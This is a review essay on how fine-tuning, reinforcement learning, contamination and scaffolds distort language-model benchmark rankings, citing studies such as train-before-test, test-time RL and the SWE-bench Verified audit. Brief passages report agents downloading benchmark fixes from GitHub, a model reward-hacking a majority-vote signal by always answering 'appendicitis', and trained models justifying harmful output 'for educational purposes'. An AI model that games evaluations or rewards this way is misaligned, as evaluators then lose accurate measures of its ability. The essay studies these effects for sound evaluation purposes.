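Equal fine-tuning changed a model's rank by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with largest changes of 21 and 16 places. If the rankings before and after tuning had been unrelated, the average change would have been about 19 places, so the untuned scores carried a good deal of information about performance after tuning. They would still have been little help to a buyer choosing between models a few places apart.

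Fine-tuning every model equally can change how whole model families compare. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and every Pythia model scored close to chance. After fine-tuning, the three families followed almost the same trend. Pythia's developers had trained it on a curated dataset with little task material, so its scores before fine-tuning understated how well it could do afterward.

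Scores near chance are also useless for predicting how larger models will do. Among the older models, MMLU accuracy began to rise above chance only at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at roughly a twentieth of that compute. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% after. Developers could therefore predict a large model's results from small models more accurately by fine-tuning the small ones first.

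### Train-before-test

If unequal preparation distorts the ranking on one benchmark, it could also explain why different benchmarks rank the same models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined this with 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks. They compared direct evaluation, which tests each model as released, with the following procedure:

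1. Take a benchmark that has at least 1,000 training examples separate from its test questions. Use at most 50,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.
2. Fine-tune a model on the training examples for five epochs, or complete passes through the data. Do this at three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights.
3. Compare the saved versions on the validation examples and keep the best.
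4. Score that version on the test questions, and rank it against the other 60 models after the same treatment.
5. Return to the original model and start again for the next benchmark.

The procedure produced 61 × 24, or 1,464, selected fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues use "model potential" to mean how well a model does on a task after the standard training for it. Using a single learning rate would be unfair if it suited some models and damaged others, as it might. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had changed all the weights.

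Equal fine-tuning increased agreement between benchmarks, raising the average Kendall's tau across pairs of benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank two models in the same order 76% of the time. At 0.76 they do so 88% of the time, so equal fine-tuning halved the disagreements.

| Measure | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
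|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The same, with non-significant score differences counted as ties | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Natural Questions Open (short factual answers) with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K with MathQA, the other mathematics benchmark | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

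Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks was low under direct evaluation, which undermines the common advice to choose a model by its score on a benchmark from the right subject. After fine-tuning, benchmarks from different subjects often showed nearly as much agreement as benchmarks from the same subject.

Part of the original disagreement was noise, since many models had scores too close to separate. When Zhang and colleagues treated these models as tied in the 2025 version of the paper, tau for direct evaluation rose to 0.58, which accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. Chance differences in scores do not easily explain the rest.

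The choice of benchmarks may make the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 and dropped five because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with fine-tuning, which means the procedure partly failed on those benchmarks. However, they also dropped one whose direct ranking ran opposite to almost all the others, and keeping it would have made direct evaluation look worse. They dropped another seven because these required longer written answers, which are slow to generate and too hard for the smallest models.

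After equal fine-tuning, the first component explained 86% of the variance, up from 70%, which is relevant to the debate about the general factor in benchmark scores. If differences in preparation created much of the variety between benchmarks, removing them should leave scores closer to a single dimension, as it did here. The models' positions on that dimension also rose with pretraining compute.

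The factor could still partly reflect how well a model learns from a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning may have turned each of the 24 tests into a test of that ability, which would make them more alike. Zhang and colleagues' best evidence against this comes from a measurement they made before any fine-tuning.

### Predicting fine-tuned results from perplexity

The measurement is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts ordinary text. At each point in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

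perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ pₙ)/n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. This means the model predicts the text as well as it would by choosing evenly among four possibilities at each step. Lower perplexity is better. Different models divide text into different tokens, so Zhang and colleagues divided the sum of the negative logarithms by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens, which makes the figures comparable across models.

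Perplexity has an advantage over a benchmark score because it involves no question format that a model could have been trained on. Zhang and colleagues also used Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and research paper abstracts from 2025, which couldn't have been in the training data because every model in the study was already out by then. They left out the Gemma models because their software gave unreliable perplexity values for them.

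Under direct evaluation, perplexity predicted benchmark results only moderately well, with an average tau of 0.48. The average rose to 0.74 when the researchers fine-tuned the models before both measurements. To test prediction properly, they then compared perplexity before fine-tuning with benchmark results after it. For base models the average tau was 0.78, about as high as the agreement between two benchmarks after fine-tuning. Much of what the fine-tuned rankings measure was therefore already present in the base models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training did not create the agreement.

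For instruction-tuned models, the figure was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark results but makes a model worse at predicting general text, which weakens the link between the two.

The makeup of the two groups may also contribute. The base models include GPT-2 and Pythia, two old families with models as small as 70 million parameters, while the smallest instruction-tuned model has about 500 million. A wider range of ability makes any ranking easier to predict, so the base models' ranking would be easier to predict even if instruction tuning had no effect. Comparing each instruction-tuned model only with its own base version would separate these explanations.

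The same caution applies to the 0.78 itself, since the correlation could be much lower among five candidates of similar size and age. (The range can't explain why train-before-test beat direct evaluation, because both used the same models.)

Perplexity is attractive because it requires no training. Zhang and colleagues also mention an intermediate option from Lin and colleagues (2024), who fine-tune a model on part of a task's data and extrapolate to the result with all of it. This requires some training of every candidate, but it uses evidence about the particular model and task.

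### What potential on one task predicts

In train-before-test, each model returns to its original state before training for the next benchmark, so its 24 scores come from 24 different fine-tuned versions. The high correlations therefore show only that if model A beats model B after both train for GSM8K, A will probably also beat B on a medical exam after both train for that exam. The version of A trained for GSM8K never took the medical exam, and only tests of transfer from trained to untrained tasks can show whether it would do better or worse than the original.

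A hospital group that can afford to fine-tune only one of five models on its own patient notes could choose which one by running train-before-test on a public medical benchmark, where training data already exists. Model rankings on the study's two medical benchmarks agreed more closely after fine-tuning, with a tau of 0.80 compared with 0.62 before. Zhang and colleagues expect rankings to carry over to practitioners' own tasks as well. But both benchmarks consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and summarising patient notes is a different kind of task.

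If the group planned to use a model as released, potential would be the wrong measure, because a model with high potential may be hard to use before anyone trains it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend train-before-test as an addition to direct evaluation, which is still the way to find out how a model performs today.

A model's potential also depends on how it is fine-tuned. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete adaptation under LoRA may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A developer with more data and computing power might improve each model further, and the models might then rank differently.

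The narrow range of tests and models is a bigger limitation. Most benchmarks are multiple-choice, and only Natural Questions Open and GSM8K require the model to write its own answer. None of the tasks involves a long series of actions in a scaffold. The models all date from before 2025 and are small by current standards. Unlike many leading models today, none was trained to reason at length before answering.

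Extending the method to leading commercial models would be difficult because some providers don't easily allow customers to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers and hope the method will encourage them to open up access. Many recent benchmarks also lack training data. Even when fine-tuning access and training data are available, the method takes substantial computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 processors to fine-tune their 56 models, and about 400 to test them.

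### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, offer a way around the lack of training data. They also argue that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is a poor way to equalise models on reasoning tasks because the result depends on which examples the evaluator picks. They fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

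This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how high a model can score. It is less clear whether it changes the rankings, because Wang and Heckel ran this check on only one model. If a better dataset raised every model's score by about the same amount, the rankings would stay the same.

Their own method has two stages. Both use reinforcement learning, and the model writes 32 responses to each question it trains on.

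1. Learn the format. The evaluator picks one question with a known answer and trains the model on it repeatedly, rewarding correct responses. The model learns what kind of answer the benchmark expects.
2. Learn from agreement. The model then answers the remaining benchmark questions without access to the correct answers. For each question, the most common of its 32 answers counts as correct, and training makes the responses that gave it more likely.

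The second stage can work because a model that can solve a problem often gives the right answer more frequently than any particular wrong one. It can also fail badly. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage with one small model on a medical diagnosis benchmark, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Because the responses nearly all agreed, the reward was high, but the accuracy was 25%.

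Training on the test questions is normally forbidden, even without the answers. To check whether it inflated scores, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The results were nearly identical. They also compared GSM8K with MathQA, as Zhang and colleagues had, and found that the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.58 to 0.91. (This is a different coefficient from Kendall's tau and usually gives higher values.)

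Wang and Heckel's comparison of their method with supervised fine-tuning is uneven. They changed only the single example in the first stage of their own method, but replaced the entire training set for supervised fine-tuning. Their method looks far more stable under these conditions, with its MATH500 scores varying by less than one point.

They then applied the method to models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After every model had the same two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared. The pattern was similar for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on MATH500. In the published results, the original scored 0.6% and its fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After the two-stage training, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

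Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. On this view, the original models could already solve most of these problems and only lacked practice answering in the expected form. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead, so some fine-tuning does seem to add ability that brief practice can't.

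The results could also mean that the original model caught up by learning what its fine-tuned versions had learned earlier, since the procedure is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, with hundreds of training steps. The second stage mainly strengthens answers that the model already gives often, which favours Wang and Heckel's view, but strengthening them across hundreds of problems could still improve skill. Some of the published scores also came from different test conditions. Wang and Heckel's own tests limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have held back models trained to reason at length.

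On the medical benchmark, which has no training set, the procedure raised the accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models reached about the level of the human doctors in an earlier study. The models had all the case information from the start, whereas a doctor must decide which tests to order, so the result applies only to the final diagnosis. Still, an evaluator who relied on direct testing would have seriously underestimated what these models could do after a little adaptation.

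The procedure also took less time than supervised fine-tuning in the one case that Wang and Heckel timed. For a very small model on GSM8K, direct evaluation took 19 minutes, their method took about two hours, and supervised fine-tuning took more than ten hours. The procedure isn't suitable for coding benchmarks, because two correct programs can look completely different and a majority vote can't identify the right answer. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried it on agents that gather information over many steps.

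## Training on one kind of task and testing on others

A transfer experiment measures a model's improvement on tasks it wasn't trained on. Unlike equal fine-tuning, it can show what happens to a model's other skills when a developer trains it on mathematics and then releases it.

1. Test the original model on a wide range of tasks to get a baseline.
2. Train a copy of it on one kind of task, such as competition mathematics.
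3. Test the copy on new problems of that kind, then on more distant tasks such as programming, and then on ordinary requests such as writing an email in a set format.
4. Compare each score with the baseline.

Researchers must give the model the same tests before and after training, with the same prompts and limit on answer length, and keep the test questions out of the training data. Training a second copy for just as long on something unrelated helps rule out gains that come only from learning the answer format. To compare two training methods, researchers have to start both from the same model.

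Scores on distant tasks can also fall. Researchers call this forgetting, although a model may still have the skill and have stopped showing it.

### A survey of reasoning models

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models trained for reasoning on twelve benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, four covered other reasoning (science, programming, planning and healthcare exams), and four covered "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

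Their measure of transfer starts from the relative gain on each benchmark:

gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average the gains within each group and divide by the average for mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × average gain in the other group / average gain in mathematics

If mathematics scores double and programming scores rise by a quarter, the index for programming is 25. A negative index means that the other scores fell.

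Huan and colleagues report the index for 15 adapted models, nine trained by supervised fine-tuning and six by reinforcement learning. On other reasoning tasks, the index was positive for eight of the nine supervised models and all six reinforcement-trained models. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine supervised models got worse, while five of the six reinforcement-trained models improved.

This is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks, because the two groups had different starting points. All six reinforcement-trained models began as base models, while seven of the nine supervised ones began as instruction-tuned models, whose scores had further to fall. OpenThinker2-7B, a supervised model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. SimpleRL-7B, trained by reinforcement learning from the corresponding base model, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores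 were within a point of each other, yet the first counts as severe forgetting and the second as a slight success. The one reinforcement-trained model with a negative index, DAPO-Qwen-32B, started at 83.8 on IFEval and dropped to 59.8.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same start

Huan and colleagues then removed this problem with a controlled comparison, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 math problems. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with correct answers. They trained another with reinforcement learning, in which it made 16 attempts at a problem and earned a reward for each correct answer.

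| Benchmark | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
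| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved all twelve scores. Supervised fine-tuning lowered seven, including all four non-reasoning ones.

Huan and colleagues' index is less informative than the scores behind it. They report 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for supervised fine-tuning on other reasoning tasks, but applying their formula to their own scores gives nearly equal values, about 84 and 86. Most of both recalculated values comes from ACPBench, where the original model scored so low that the relative gain was more than fivefold. Without that benchmark, the index would be about 15 for reinforcement learning and zero for supervised fine-tuning.

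The supervised model also probably forgot less than its scores suggest. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should get about half of them right, and a score of 2.3 probably means that the model rarely gave a usable answer. Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen's finished version of the 14B model, which can run with or without written reasoning. It scored 5.5 on HaluEval with reasoning and 70.7 without it. On IFEval, it scored 42.9 with reasoning and 90.5 without it. The weights were the same in both modes, so lost knowledge can't explain the gaps.

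In one example of how such a failure can happen, the supervised model produced thousands of repetitive tokens about how to begin when asked to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. However, another copy trained on solutions without the long reasoning also did worse on all four non-reasoning tests, so long reasoning is not the whole explanation. A fault in how the model responds may be easier to repair than missing knowledge, though either would serve a user badly.

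Reinforcement learning also changed the model's output less than supervised fine-tuning did. Huan and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. On IFEval, it was 0.019 for the reinforcement-trained copy and 0.283 for the copy trained on solutions without long reasoning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning here imposed another model's style. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more even mix of skills, but that gains outside mathematics were limited.

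### Data and training time as rival explanations

Two studies from 2026 dispute that supervised fine-tuning inherently transfers poorly. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave supervised fine-tuning less data than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning in those comparisons used eight attempts per problem, while a typical supervised dataset contains one correct solution for each.

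An initial experiment with Qwen2.5-7B confirmed the usual result. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's average on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse. Supervised fine-tuning nearly caught up when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It matched reinforcement learning when the data also included about 98,000 incorrect attempts, which may still contain useful steps. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of solutions, 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger one, did slightly better than reinforcement learning.

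That best mixture depends on a model already trained by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, but it does suggest that the amount and source of the data matter more than the training method alone. Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rarer problem-solving methods, and found that models trained on more data used those methods more often on other tasks.

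Some of the transfer in their results may come from answer format. The original model scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 45.7. The model plausibly learned to reason before answering and to finish with an answer the scorer could parse, since mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it that much about law or biology.

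Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suggest that short training explains the weak transfer instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues, who had stopped after one and a half. When Ren and colleagues continued for eight passes, scores on several other tasks first fell while responses became very long, then recovered and passed the original level as responses shortened.

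Repeating examples helped even when the number of training steps stayed the same. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. A researcher who tests only once, early in training, could therefore report forgetting that would have disappeared with more training.

### Conditions that favour broad transfer

Ren and colleagues also varied the training data. These are their results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes:

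| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

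The most surprising result is that training on Countdown, a game about combining numbers to reach a target, raised the graduate science score by nine points, even though the game contains no science. Ren and colleagues infer that models can carry over procedures such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach. The training may also have elicited ability the model already had by getting it to work for longer before answering.

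Smaller, weaker models gained little from the same data or got worse, sometimes even in mathematics, and their responses grew longer. After training on long reasoning, models also produced harmful material more often, sometimes first writing a justification such as "for educational purposes".

Training therefore tends to transfer broadly when the starting model is capable, the solutions are correct and include the reasoning, and the model gets enough practice, through either more attempts per problem or more passes through the data. Without these conditions, gains tend to be narrow and performance on other tasks tends to fall. Very aggressive training can also cause losses. When Ren and colleagues doubled the number of passes, raised the learning rate and never reduced it, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics.

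The evidence for this pattern is only moderately strong, because most of it comes from Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters and from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that poor transfer may result from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. There is decent evidence that reinforcement learning puts existing skills at less risk, but not that it always transfers better.

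Even when transfer is broad, the gain on the benchmark closest to the training usually overstates the gains elsewhere. Training on the long mathematics solutions raised scores by 51 points on AIME, 18 on programming, 19 on science and five on following instructions. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on programming instead, it scored higher on LiveCodeBench (66.9) and lower on AIME (60.3) than the mathematics-trained version.

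### A contest system and its successor

Controlled experiments like these are rare for leading commercial models, so the evidence for those models comes from comparing systems that differ in several ways. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the reasoning model o1 with the later o3 and with o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

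OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and adding a hand-built procedure for selecting which programs to submit. For each part of a problem, the system generated 10,000 programs and grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier Olympiads.

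On Codeforces, a contest website with chess-style ratings, o1 reached 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and adding the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. About three-quarters of the improvement came from software around the model, and the software relied on features of contests such as sample tests. OpenAI notes that it couldn't use such tactics on HackerRank Astra, a set of software projects without public tests.

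An early version of o3 reached 2724 without a comparable hand-built procedure. On the 2024 Olympiad problems, with 50 submissions each, the specialised model, o1-ioi, scored 213 points and a later version of o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14, so it could often write a good program but failed to select it when limited to 50 submissions.

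To guard against contamination, OpenAI chose Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended and searched the training data for the Olympiad problems. The o3 model also scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, so its progress extended beyond contests.

This comparison can't establish that broad training beats narrow training, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1. The paper also gives no score for o1-ioi outside contests, so the extra contest training may have improved its software engineering, worsened it, or had no effect. The comparison supports only the conclusion that a higher contest rating obtained largely through contest-specific selection is weak evidence of better software engineering.

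### The two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The other well-known case concerns ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids. A test taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

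OpenAI had trained this preview on 75% of the public training set. The model had therefore practiced the task it was tested on, though there is no sign that it had seen the test items. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the public training tasks are meant to expose test takers to the basic concepts they need. Such training was also common among competitors. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* reports that some of the leading 2024 entries used language models fine-tuned on expanded versions of the training set.

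ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores, 41% at low reasoning and 53% at medium, for the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI data. If nothing else had changed between versions, the difference in scores would be a good estimate of how much that training helped.

The released model also differed from the preview in other ways. ARC Prize says it was a different model, with image input added, further tuning for chat and less computing power per task, and The Decoder reports that it was also smaller. The medium setting returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Any of these could account for part of the gap. Testing the preview model without the ARC training would settle the question, but ARC Prize had not run that test when it announced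 the result.

The case is better evidence about the benchmark than about o3. By December 2024, a large combination of entries from ARC Prize's competition on Kaggle, a data science website, had scored 81% on the private tasks with little computing power. These programs could do almost nothing else, yet they came close to the preview's score. A system could therefore score high on ARC-AGI-1 with or without broad ability.

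### Fresh and altered questions

An evaluator who suspects contamination can write new questions of the same kind, or alter the old ones by changing the numbers in a word problem, for example. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the old questions and can solve a share p of any others. Then

old score = m + (1 − m)p

fresh score = p

If the model scores 60% on the old questions and 50% on equally hard new ones, m is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 20%.

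The calculation fails if the new questions are harder. The released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize designed the second benchmark to be more difficult, so the drop can't be used to measure contamination. Evaluators can check for this by giving both sets to a model that could not have seen the old questions. If its score falls just as much, the new set is probably harder.

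Chance can also produce a drop. The o3 preview scored 82.8% on 400 public evaluation tasks and 75.7% on 100 semi-private ones, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap's standard error is about 4.7 points, so a gap this large would not be unusual even if the two sets were equally hard and the model had memorised nothing.

A real drop in score on new, equally hard questions means that something about the old ones helped the model. It may have memorised answers, or its training may have fitted the original wording so closely that small changes lower its score. If the score doesn't drop, memorised answers probably explain little of it, but the model could still have been trained heavily on that type of question.

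| Main source of the high score | Fresh questions of the same type | Different tasks that need the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Lower | Lower |
| Practice with the type of task | High | Lower |
| Broader ability | High | High |

Fresh questions can expose memorised answers, but only a transfer test can distinguish practice from broader ability.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

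Contamination and faulty tests can both distort a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark contains 500 bugs from public Python projects, and a model's fix counts only if it passes tests the model hasn't seen. Engineers working with OpenAI selected these problems from an earlier version in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports a new audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

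- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct repairs, for example because they required a function name that the description never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for features the description did not request.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

These percentages apply to problems OpenAI chose because models struggled with them, not to the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure improvement.

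A model could pass some of the flawed tests if it had seen the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but was missing from the task description, and roughly which software version introduced it.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns for each problem. GPT-5 had the answers, so a separate model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so they had evidently seen at least part of the benchmark in training.

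OpenAI concludes that higher scores on this benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. That goes further than the evidence, because the audit doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to each model's score. The effect could still be large, since 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points and the best score had risen by only six points in the previous six months. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

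OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer and milder signs of contamination under the same procedure. Using it reduces the risk of memorised repairs but does not show whether training on this kind of task carries over to other programming work.

### Measuring contamination and overtraining separately

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, try to measure contamination and, separately, "biased overtraining", in which a developer concentrates on the areas that benchmarks cover and neglects others. Their system, ArxivRoll, creates private tests from newly posted research papers. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones, or choose the passage that comes next. The researchers use each set of tests once and then publish it.

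For contamination, they compare a public score P with a private score C in the same field. For one pair of tests, the measure is

2(P − C) / (P + C)

A model that scores 80% on a public mathematics benchmark and 60% on the private one would get 0.29. The measure of overtraining is how widely a model's private scores vary between fields. A model that scores 60% on every private test shows no sign of overtraining, however high its public scores are.

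Scores on the private tests are fairly stable. When the researchers generated the computer science set 32 times from the same papers, one model's scores had a standard deviation below one point. Model rankings also agreed reasonably well with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.76.

The two measures do not give a clean separation. Solving a mathematics problem and ordering sentences from a mathematics paper are different tasks, so a model trained only on the public format would show a large gap even if it had never seen the questions. Liang and colleagues would count that gap as contamination. Variation between fields could also arise because some fields have harder papers. To isolate memorised answers, the private test would need to use the same kind of question as the public one, at the same difficulty.

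## Changing the scaffold while the model stays the same

Fine-tuning changes the model, so a higher score afterwards may reflect new ability. An evaluator can rule out that explanation by running the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. Because the weights stay the same, a consistent difference in scores must come from the scaffold or from how well the model works with it.

The other test conditions have to match, or their effects will be mixed with the scaffold's:

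- Token budget: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while the minimal mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The same token limit could stop one much earlier than the other.
- Tools: a model that can run code may calculate something that another model has to work out in text.
- Scoring: an answer checker can reject a correct answer because one scaffold adds a line break.
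- Retries: a scaffold that repeats a failed request has an advantage over one that gives up.
- Access to answers: an agent with an internet connection may find the solution online.

Liu and Han (2026) measured those token counts in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They initially gave coding agents web access, and agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the answer, the project's own fix, from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. They also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so some reported scaffold effects may be due to incomplete connections.

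An evaluator comparing scaffolds can't hold everything fixed, because tools and memory are part of a scaffold. Changing a single component, such as how the scaffold shortens old conversations, shows what that component does. Comparing whole products helps a buyer choose between them, but doesn't show which component caused a difference in their results.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

One of the largest gaps between scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each turn, the player sees the grid and then presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes an action. There are no instructions, so the player must discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. The games contain no words or numbers and require only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

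Each game has several levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned, which makes memory important. ARC Prize built 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition.

The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. If h is roughly the median number of actions among the human testers who finished a level, and a is the number the AI took, then the level score, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it from the official scorer, is

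S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

or zero if the AI doesn't finish the level. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.) Squaring makes wasted actions expensive. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many, the most that ARC Prize allows, gets 4%.

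Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on. Suppose a game has six levels and the human baseline is 20 actions for each. An AI finishes the first four levels in 20, 25, 40 and 40 actions, then fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.25, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 4.03/21

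or about 19%, even though it finished two-thirds of the levels. A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which keeps the total at or below 100%.

Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason at length, or run code if the scaffold permits it, without lowering its score. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best tester to the median on 14 April 2026, raised the limit from 1 to 1.15 and republished 15 games. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable.

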